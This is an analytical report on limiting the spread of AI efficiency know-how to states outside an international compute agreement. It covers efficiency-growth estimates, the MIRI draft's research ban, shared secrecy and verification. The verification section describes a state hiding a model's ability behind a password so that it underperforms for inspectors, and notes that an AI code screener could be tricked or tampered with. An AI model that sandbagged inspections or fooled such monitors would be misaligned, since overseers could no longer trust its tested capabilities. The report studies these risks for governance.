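# Restricting the Spread of Efficiency-Improving AI Know-How to States Outside an Agreement

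## What efficiency know-how is and why it weakens limits on compute

Efficiency know-how is the techniques and design knowledge that let an AI system reach a given performance with less computing power. It weakens proposed international agreements on dangerous AI because these tend to rely on limiting computing power. Suppose a group of states agrees not to train AI systems above a certain size. Anyone who learns a better training method can then build a system as capable as a prohibited one while staying below that size, or build it with the chips they already have. The states bound by the agreement (the parties) can promise one another not to do this, but a state outside it has made no such promise, so the parties can only try to keep the methods from reaching it. They might use secrecy, restraint in publishing, classification, export control or limits on where researchers may work. How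 effective these measures could be depends on what the know-how consists of and how fast it accumulates.

### Why agreements control compute

AI developers work with three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Data is the material the model learns from, and algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working system.

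Compute is by far the easiest of the three to inspect. Anyone can copy a dataset, and an algorithm may fit on a page, but a large training run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their verification scheme on that fact in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to the development of superhuman AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

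The MIRI draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need neither. These rules would have prohibited training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the first and 5 × 10²⁴ for the second. The drafters admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, so they chose low thresholds.

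A compute threshold is therefore a proxy for a level of capability, and the compute needed to reach that level falls whenever someone finds a better method. Barnett separates two consequences. Inside monitored data centres, a dangerous model may come to fit under the legal limit, and the parties must then lower the limit. Elsewhere, the same model may come to fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and lowering the limit does not help unless inspectors can find those clusters. At the extreme, a single consumer graphics card would be enough, and control through compute would no longer be possible. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and the spread of hardware as only "difficult", which seems right because inspectors can in principle find and remove a chip.

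### What the term covers

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the wider category of "algorithmic insights". These are novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. Efficiency know-how is the subset that saves compute. The study sorts the insights by the stage at which a developer applies them.

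Some efficiency techniques apply to the main training run. The well-known "Chinchilla" result of 2022, for example, showed that developers had been making their models too large for their compute budgets and training them on too little text. Correcting the balance produced a better model with the same compute.

Post-training insights improve a model after that run, usually at low cost. For example, developers learned to train models to work through a problem in steps before answering. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this improved early models' results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as roughly ten times the training compute would have, although such models cost more to run.

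The remaining class concerns inference, the running of a finished model. A simple example is quantisation, in which the developer stores the model's numbers at lower precision, so the model takes up less memory and runs on less hardware.

RAND's definition excludes chips, raw datasets, general knowledge that is already public, and model weights (the learned numbers in a trained model). Data is harder to separate from insights than it seems, because a method for cleaning web text is an insight even though the text itself is data. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the progress that people credit to algorithms.

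A thief who takes a model's weights can run that model at once, while one who takes a training method gets no model but can apply the method to every later one, given chips, data and competent engineers. Know-how can also spread more easily. Weights are large files, about a terabyte for the largest open models by Barnett's account, and a company can guard the servers that hold them. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

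### How researchers measure efficiency progress

If an old method needs an amount of compute C to reach some score, and a new method needs only C/10 to reach the same score, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain since some reference date. A state whose chips can deliver 10²² FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year, has 10²³ FLOP of effective compute. In an early measurement cited by *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, fell by 97.7% in seven years.

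For language models the standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data and error on standard bodies of text. They started from a known scaling law, in which the error L falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of data D rise:

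L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. The paper then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication, and estimated the growth rates that best matched the record. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, adding these two rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. The compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold gain each year.

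The estimate covers only the main training run. It also treats all laboratories in a given year as equally good, which they are not. Anson Ho, its lead author, concedes in the Epoch AI review that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

Work since 2025 has produced both higher and lower estimates. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025), one of the drafters of the MIRI agreement, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly compute requirements fall for developers matching a capability that someone has already reached. For each score on a composite benchmark, Scher tracked the lowest training compute yet used to reach it and fitted a line to the decline. The median across scores was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged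 from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, which is a reason to doubt the method. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic replying to the post objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, but agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up.

The catch-up rate is the relevant one for an outside state, because such a state follows the leaders. But Scher's figure for that rate includes distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An outside state that cannot use the leaders' models should therefore expect to catch up more slowly.

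Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Lower figures come from work that isolates particular components. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price users pay for inference at a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It then looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so competition keeps their prices near cost. Dividing out cheaper hardware left about threefold a year for algorithms. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) holds data and model size fixed and gets only about 1.6-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, giving half the weight to inference prices, and gets about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5.

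These studies measure different things, so averaging them would not be very informative. Threefold a year is a reasonable working figure for steady improvement in methods, but a cautious planner should allow for tenfold or more a year where followers can learn from finished models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single yearly rate of efficiency improvement assumes that a technique helps a small developer as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models and removing modern components one at a time. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. With published estimates added for what the team could not test, the estimated total gain at small scale was under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had implied for 2012 to 2023.

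Scale explained most of the gap. To reach an easy performance target, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM, the older design it replaced. For a harder target, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, around 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, raises the advantage to 352-fold. The Chinchilla correction multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else in the tally multiplies it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain may be only 20-fold over the whole period, which is less than hardware delivered in a decade.

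This seems to favor the parties, since a state with few chips would gain little from the leaders' methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute.

I would not lean on it heavily, one might say, and the numbers show why.

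Gundlach and colleagues found small gains at around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a million times below the lower threshold in the MIRI draft. A state able to train at 10²² FLOP is close to the 2023 budgets at which the large gains appear, so the only techniques it would miss because of scale dependence are those that help only at much larger scales. The large-scale figures are also extrapolated from LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls an extrapolation of that size heroic.

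*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another reading of the same evidence, that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because their compute was growing and they needed such methods. A state with a small, fixed stock of chips would have strong reason to search for methods suited to small scale instead.

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% (on a logarithmic scale) of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Both have been public for years, so the parties can withhold only future techniques. Because a scale-dependent technique may look unimpressive in a small test, a state with little compute could have the right idea and fail to recognise it. That makes it harder for such a state to rediscover the technique on its own, and it makes a leak from a laboratory that has run the large test more valuable.

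*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly concludes that leading companies could considerably slow developers with little compute by keeping innovations to themselves, but that those developers still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether.

### How a threshold erodes

Suppose a dangerous system needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, the MIRI draft's upper threshold. It drops out of monitoring once it needs only 10²² FLOP, the lower threshold. If better methods divide the compute needed by g each year, this 100-fold reduction takes ln 100 / ln g years. At threefold a year, that is 4.6 / 1.1, or about 4.2 years. The requirement falls to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 1.2 × 10²² after four.

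The answer depends heavily on which estimate one believes:

| Gain per year | Basis | Years from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 9.8 |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, main training run, 2023 budgets | 6.2 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, main training run, rounded | 4.2 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 2.0 |
| 20× | Scher, overall view of catch-up | 1.5 |
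| 60× | Scher, weighted average for 2023–2025 | 1.1 |

The calculation assumes that research continues at its past pace and that every new method reaches everyone immediately. An agreement could make either assumption false by stopping the research or by keeping its results from outside states.

The thresholds don't legally bind an outside state, so its limit is its stock of chips. If it can manage 10²³ FLOP, it needs only a tenfold efficiency gain, which takes 2.1 years at the threefold rate. Its stock may grow as well. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year, the product of a 1.5-fold gain from better hardware, 2.5-fold from rising investment and threefold from algorithms. Controls on chip sales can hold down the gains from hardware and investment, but not those from algorithms.

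### Who is outside

The value of withholding know-how depends on which states have joined the agreement. The United States and China may both be parties, with the outside states having little compute, or a major AI power may stay outside. These two situations need separate treatment.

If the United States and China both join the agreement, its parties will hold most of the leading laboratories and have great leverage over the chip supply. An outside state would be short of chips, and a tenfold gain in efficiency would help it as much as having ten times as many. Most new know-how would originate within the parties' borders, so keeping it secret could limit what outside states learn. Scher and colleagues guess that a US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would hold for a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up with today's frontier.

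A major power outside the agreement has its own chips, laboratories and researchers. It can test ideas at large scale and will find many techniques for itself, so the parties' secrecy withholds only what it has not already discovered. Whatever it publishes also reaches every other outside state. Scher and colleagues estimate that, if the United States pauses alone, the lag before an outside state reaches the leaders' level would be around six months.

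## Stopping the research or keeping it secret: what an agreement could require

The parties to an agreement could keep new efficiency know-how from outside states in two ways. Under a research ban, they stop searching for more efficient methods, so they produce little new know-how that could leak. Under shared secrecy, they continue the research but keep the results among themselves. The most complete text of a research ban is in the November 2025 version of MIRI's draft agreement. Shared secrecy seems to have no comparable treaty text, so one has to piece together its design from proposals for alliances and work on verification.

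### What each design still has to guard

When a research ban takes effect, the leading companies will still hold methods that they have never published, and many of their staff will know them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for checking or supporting a ban, one of which is to secure these unpublished methods. If no company leaks or publishes them, outsiders can learn only what open-source developers know, which may be several months behind the leaders. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much compute to get the same result. Scher expects such secrecy to delay a prohibited project at first but to give no continuing assurance, partly because the secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

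The parties to a ban must also watch for covert projects on their own territory and for researchers who accidentally discover a better method while doing permitted work.

Under shared secrecy, the stock of secret methods keeps growing. Three years of research at the threefold yearly rate would put the parties 27-fold ahead of a state that learned nothing in that time. Outside states do their own research, so the real gap would be smaller, but a theft in the third year would still yield far more than one on the first day. The number of people who need the methods for their work also grows.

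Keeping the research secret lets the parties maintain their lead by continuing to improve their methods. Under a ban their methods stop improving, and any outside state that keeps working will eventually pass them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a reason to expect this to take longer than the initial gap suggests. In Gan's economic model, a follower advances through its own research and through know-how that reaches it from the leader. Less know-how reaches it as the gap closes, so its last steps are the slowest.

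### The research ban in the MIRI draft

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance the world toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or undermine the checking of compliance. It names four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing resources needed to develop it;
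- methods of spreading training over many sites, if they would allow development outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- better designs for AI chips.

The article permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, as long as the research does not advance general abilities toward superintelligence.

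Under the draft agreement, a Research Controls division with a representative from every party sorts restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but the party where it takes place must monitor it and open it to the division's review. Prohibited research must stop. As conditions change, the division can change which research belongs in each class and which research is restricted at all.

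The paragraph that matters most for outside states forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research. It covers funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing, as well as supplying controlled tools or chips. The drafters wanted to close a gap between jurisdictions. Without this paragraph, a company in one country could hire an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, and each government could hold that the offence took place elsewhere. The drafters cite as precedent US law that makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone creates it.

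The duty not to share applies only to prohibited research, so a controlled project could still publish a result that helps an outside state. To close this gap, Scher proposes that high-risk organisations submit controlled research for review before publication.

### Why the drafters want to stop the research

The drafters call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea", and give three reasons for doing it here.

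The first is the steady fall in compute requirements, which they put at roughly threefold a year, using an estimate by Ho and colleagues. This fall would weaken the draft's own limit on chips, which prohibits clusters larger than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) or the equivalent outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the drafters' calculation, a cluster of that size would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. After two years of threefold gains, the same unmonitored cluster could train a model as capable as a prohibited one in about 81 days.

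The second is a sudden jump in efficiency. A steady decline in compute needs gives the parties time to lower their thresholds, but a jump may not. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, or close to two years of average progress. The transformer may be a weaker example than that figure suggests, because later work by Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grew with the size of the training run. Developers therefore got much of the gain over several years.

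The third is that an approach to AI other than today's deep learning might succeed with far less compute, in which case thresholds set for deep learning would offer little protection.

Only the first of these is a forecast from a measured trend. The other two concern events whose timing nobody can predict, and they apply to outside states as much as to the parties. A ban lowers the chance that a jump happens inside the coalition and then spreads outside it, but not the chance that one happens elsewhere.

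### Who would come under supervision

Article IX covers enforcement. Each party sets up or empowers a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations, and runs a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. The international measures include interviews with people who have worked on restricted topics or now work close to them, monitoring of where they work, and auditors placed permanently in selected high-risk organisations. The United States and China conduct the interviews and supply the auditors, and a researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The draft also provides for offering former AI researchers other work, as a programme in the 1990s did for Soviet weapons scientists.

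The scheme depends on the number of people being small. The drafters added up the contributors named in six model reports, including those for GPT-5 and Kimi K2, and got 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, they estimated that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. The group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, who led an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large compute budget. Wider definitions include the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, the million or so who work for the most relevant hardware companies, and perhaps tens of millions who have basic technical knowledge of AI.

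These figures are reasonable estimates of how many people can advance AI research. They understate the problem of containing a method that already exists, since a competent engineer who could not have invented it may be able to apply it after hearing it explained. They also leave out AI systems, which Scher expects to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. Such systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

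Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid legal risk. If efficiency gains shrank in the same proportion, which is a strong assumption, they would fall from threefold a year to between 1% and 12% a year. Scher calls the guess speculative and says it depends on whether enforcement is credible.

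### How the November version narrowed the ban

An earlier version of MIRI's proposal is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its Articles VIII and IX go considerably further.

| Subject | Book-website version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Any gain in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using frontier models | Training methods that would dramatically reduce the compute needed for development |
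| Training outside large data centres | All distributed methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Distributed methods that allow development outside monitored sites, and methods designed to evade thresholds |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Interviews and auditors | Staff of an international agency | The United States and China |
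| Tracking of researchers | Employment and whereabouts | Employment |

The narrower text is easier to defend politically and would not affect most computer scientists, but it fits poorly with the drafters' first reason for a ban. Most of the techniques that Gundlach and colleagues tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. A 1.2-fold gain is not dramatic, but six such gains multiply to a factor of three, which is a year of progress on the usual estimate.

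The new wording also drops efficiency in deployment and use. On a plain reading, the ban would no longer cover a better way of compressing a finished model to run on fewer chips, even though an outside state with few chips would want such a method. The drafters' commentary on the November text is broader than the text itself, stating that the prohibition would have to cover anything that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, including work on inference. The Research Controls division would have to decide whether to enforce the text or the commentary.

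### Shared secrecy, and know-how as a reward for joining

The clearest model for shared secrecy is an alliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal for the United States, allied governments and companies to develop advanced AI together in a partnership. One purpose is to protect the systems and the technical insights behind them from theft. The paper compares the partnership with the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which gives allies limited access to the aircraft and the United States first access to its advanced capabilities, and with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, whose members share highly sensitive material under strict rules. It concedes that the United States may not want to share at all, and that secrecy can prevent proper debate about facts and policies.

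Such an alliance would presumably leave China outside, and withholding know-how achieves least in that case. Bringing China in would mean that two rivals share their best methods with each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that governments hesitate even over joint safety research because it can advance a rival's capabilities relative to their own and expose sensitive information.

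Access to the know-how could give a state a reason to join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists several similar incentives, including pooled research, a joint laboratory and preferential trade. Know-how is an attractive incentive because it costs almost nothing to copy and can be very valuable to a state with few chips. The incentive is stronger when the parties keep the know-how secret, because a state does not need to join to obtain what is already public.

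The parties cannot take back know-how once they have shared it. A state could join the agreement, learn the methods and leave. The MIRI draft requires consensus on the executive council before chip-making equipment passes even from one party to another, because a country might build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. The draft also obliges a withdrawing state to help neutralise its AI hardware over 12 months. No equivalent exists for knowledge, because inspectors cannot confirm that a state has forgotten a method.

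In a post on states that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI suggests that the coalition offer other kinds of rewards: use of its computing clusters for beneficial applications, technical assistance, and help for poorer countries with the costs of monitoring. The coalition can withdraw all of these. They suit a research ban, which would leave few new methods to share. Under shared secrecy, the parties could do something similar by giving new members finished models, or only older methods, until those members had proved reliable.

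According to the report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a state that shares AI knowledge would need to confirm afterwards that the recipient does not pass it on, does not divert it to forbidden uses such as weapons, and protects it against theft. In the report's assessment, such agreements are workable today only where the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse.

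The recipient also has to worry that the sender has kept back a better method. It can test the method it receives, but it may have no way of knowing whether a better one exists. A prospective member would therefore value the reward less, perhaps much less. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise a further problem with relying on secrecy. They think governments and companies may need to restrict publication of the riskiest algorithmic secrets, but they leave open what protection would cost and what anyone could do to limit the spread of a secret once it is out.

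### What inspectors would learn

Checking compliance requires letting foreigners inspect, and they may learn something they can use. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol partly because effective inspection would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies.

The problem is mild for chips, because an inspector who walks through a data centre sees little that matters beyond the layout, hardware and cabling. But a company's training code may be the most sensitive thing it has to declare, because it contains the company's discoveries, and a good engineer could remember the main idea after seeing it. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) take this as a reason to reject formal treaties. They argue that monitoring would probably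 require deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, and that states are highly unlikely to grant it when so much money and security is at stake.

The MIRI draft has this weakness because its auditors come from the United States and China, the two states with most to gain from each other's methods. It also requires the agreement's technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments, unfiltered. The draft says inspectors' reports should keep as much as possible confidential, and suggests borrowing a rule from intelligence alliances, under which a recipient may not pass information to a third party without the originator's permission. That would protect know-how against outside states but would not stop the recipient from learning it.

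Verification researchers have responded mainly by trying to avoid having people read the code. Scher suggests that an AI system screen all code at high-risk organisations and report only findings relevant to compliance, such as that a piece of code implements a novel training algorithm. Human inspectors would see the findings but not the code. This would still require a way to verify that the screening covers all the code every time and that nobody has tricked or tampered with the AI.

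Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic way to check a company's code without showing it to inspectors. The company runs the code through a function that produces a short string, and gives the string to the inspectors. They cannot reconstruct the code from it, but any later change to the code would produce a different string. Both sides also build a neutral data centre, examine its hardware together and watch it continuously. A checking program there confirms that the code matches the string, tests it against the rules and reports the result. Harack and colleagues think that serious work could make checks on data-centre computations possible within a few years, but say it is not yet clear whether anyone can build the neutral data centre.

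Even this arrangement can leak information. If inspectors submit a test that checks whether the code uses a particular algorithm, they learn something about the company's methods from the result, and they could learn a lot from many such tests. The company will therefore want to read each test before agreeing to it. The inspectors will be reluctant to show the tests, since a company that intends to cheat could write code to pass them. Harack and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate over this and do not know where they would end up.

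A research ban makes it easier to inspect training runs without spreading secret methods. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized training runs use approved methods, possibly from a fixed list. If those methods are already public, inspectors learn nothing new by recognising them. Under shared secrecy, the approved methods are secret, and inspectors or their software must know them to recognise them, so every inspection body becomes another place from which they can leak.

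Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could work together on this problem. Of the four areas of safety research they compared, verification mechanisms and shared protocols looked most suitable for cooperation. American and Soviet scientists cooperated in a similar way during the Cold War, jointly testing ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons.

### Telling permitted secrets from forbidden ones

Under a research ban, secrecy is suspicious. If a training run uses a previously unseen method, someone has probably done prohibited research. Violators may also reveal themselves by publishing or holding meetings, and Scher recommends that inspectors follow the open literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear science. If the parties permit secret research, these signs are much less useful, because a closed laboratory with unfamiliar methods could be complying with the agreement.

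Harack and colleagues give an example of how a state could exploit this. The state finds a better training algorithm and does not declare it. It then uses the algorithm to train a model within the compute limit, and makes the model perform poorly unless the user enters a password. Inspectors who test the model see roughly the ability they would expect from the declared compute, while the state has a much stronger system. How much ability a state can hide this way depends on how far secret methods are ahead of the ones inspectors know about, a gap Harack and colleagues call an "algorithmic overhang".

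One possible remedy is to improve open-source methods until the gap is small. That would defeat the purpose of withholding know-how, since outside states would get the same methods. The alternative is to share the best algorithms only among a group of experts or representatives of key states, so that inspectors know what performance to expect. Keeping those algorithms secret within the group would then be part of the verification system. But a state that plans to cheat will not share its best method, and the others may be unable to prove that it exists.

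Covert research is a problem for a ban as well. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest part of verification. According to an analysis by Barnett that Scher cites, around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Nobody knows of a way to find every cluster that small. Confirming that an idea works at large scale takes much more compute, so a covert group might discover a method and then need a monitored data centre to exploit it, where a code review would catch it. A state with a large enough secret data centre could avoid that review.

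The sources disagree about how much whistleblowers can help to expose covert projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the most effective means of finding them. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010, and suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Harack and colleagues are sceptical where a state's security is at stake, because a government can staff a secret project with loyal people, keep them away from interviewers and threaten their relatives. The report treats whistleblowing as useful for detecting academic research in open societies but unreliable for detecting secret state projects.

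The scepticism seems justified for the projects that matter most. This weakens Article IX, whose international measures rely mainly on interviews, employment records and auditors. Those measures are better suited to companies and universities that have declared themselves. Harack and colleagues would focus on monitoring hardware and combine several imperfect checks. If a cheat has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another, the chance of evading both is 1%, provided the two are independent. But an undiscovered data centre would evade many of the checks at once.

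In Gan's model, such difficulties grow with time. Two countries can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either gains from cooperating. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret effort would reach the frozen frontier sooner and leave the other side less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the pause is sustainable through month 18.9, or through month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on Gan's inputs and are not a forecast, but they give some idea of how much longer a pause could last if monitoring were cheaper.

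### Objections to a research ban

A fair criticism of a research ban is that nobody can say in advance what it would cover. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's training, is a standard example of a safety technique that also made models more capable. Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict, and declines to say where the boundary should lie. To address this, the draft agreement would explicitly permit applied work and have the Research Controls division answer researchers' questions and adjust the definitions. The boundary would still be vague, but an institution would be responsible for interpreting it, as in many regulatory systems. A precise public list would be clearer, but it would show outside states which lines of research the parties consider most promising.

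Scher warns that bad actors could use the supervision of scientists for political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. The drafters accept that governments could abuse parts of the agreement, and propose narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that the alternative is worse, since whoever first controlled a superintelligence could hold unchecked power. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is near and controllable by its owner. Dropping the monitoring of researchers' whereabouts is a more concrete concession. Scher would have software do most of the reading and call in a person only when it flags something. But Harack and colleagues point out that a system with full access to key researchers' activities would be an extraordinarily valuable target for spies, so close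 supervision could cause the leaks that the parties fear.

The objection most relevant to efficiency know-how is that outside states will continue the research. McBride and Thierer expect other countries to use any American restraint to catch up or race ahead, and they believe that states cheat when their security is threatened. MIRI agrees that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely fail, because the second-placed country would catch up and continue. They disagree about whether China would join an agreement and comply. McBride and Thierer doubt it, and note that China declined to sign even a nonbinding document on military AI. MIRI's case depends on the American and Chinese governments coming to see superintelligence as a threat to themselves, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not currently exist.

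If both did join, MIRI expects the coalition to hold back the remaining states mainly by denying them chips. Existing chips wear out and become obsolete, and no state outside the present supply chain could easily replace them. The duty not to assist would also apply to citizens of the parties when they are abroad. If a project still moved toward superintelligence, the draft would allow sanctions, then cyber operations, and, as a last resort, the seizure or destruction of hardware. MIRI admits that algorithmic progress elsewhere could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute, but thinks this would take a state with few chips many years.

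That is plausible for a state working alone, since the threefold yearly gain came from the whole world's research and most of that research would have stopped. It is much less plausible for a state that can learn from the parties' existing models or recruit their researchers, and it does not apply to a major power with large data centres of its own. MIRI relies on persuading or pressuring such powers to join. It considers it vital that every country with very large numbers of advanced chips does so, and would use trade, access to technology and, if necessary, sanctions.

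## What outside states can learn without a leak

Even if the parties kept every secret, an outside state could learn in four ways. It could rediscover a withheld technique, see from a finished product that something is possible and then work out how to do it, study open-weight models, or pay for access to the parties' models and distil them. Distillation copies what a model can do, so the state would not need to understand the training method it lacks.

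Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) covers most of this topic by examining whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI considers three routes for developers with less compute: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, replicating the leaders' methods, and using the leaders' models, mainly by training on their outputs. A route narrows the gap only if it helps these developers more than it helps the leaders. If both groups save the same fraction of their compute, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

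### Finding methods independently

A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to look for savings. A developer with small training runs can also risk trying an unusual design, because a failed run costs it far less than it would cost the leaders. Epoch AI cites two techniques from the Chinese company DeepSeek, MLA and GRPO, as examples of what such developers can invent.

MLA (multi-head latent attention) compresses the record that a language model keeps of the text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory to run. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) simplifies reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. This saves the compute needed by an older method, which trains a second model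 to judge how well each attempt is going.

Some efficiency know-how therefore originates outside the leading American companies. If China stayed outside an agreement, the parties could not control the next technique of this kind or decide whether its inventors published it.

Epoch AI still doubts that developers with little compute will out-invent the leaders. Finding out whether an idea works takes compute, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. Some of the best ideas help more at large scale. The leaders also have at least their share of talented researchers. The largest advances, including modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute, but finds it telling that the companies with the most compute made them.

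### Imitation after a product appears

An advance is easier to rediscover once somebody has shown that it is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, reasoning that other runners believed it could be done once one of them had done it. After such a demonstration, a laboratory can justify putting a large team on a single idea instead of having to spread its effort over many, most of which will fail.

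The best-documented case is RoseTTAFold, a system that predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. A small academic team built it within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, a similar system from Google DeepMind. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture, its training objectives or the refinements that made training work. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day RoseTTAFold came out.

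RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10²¹. So an outline and seven months of work were enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The details DeepMind had held back may explain much of the ten-point gap, though the smaller training run could also explain some of it.

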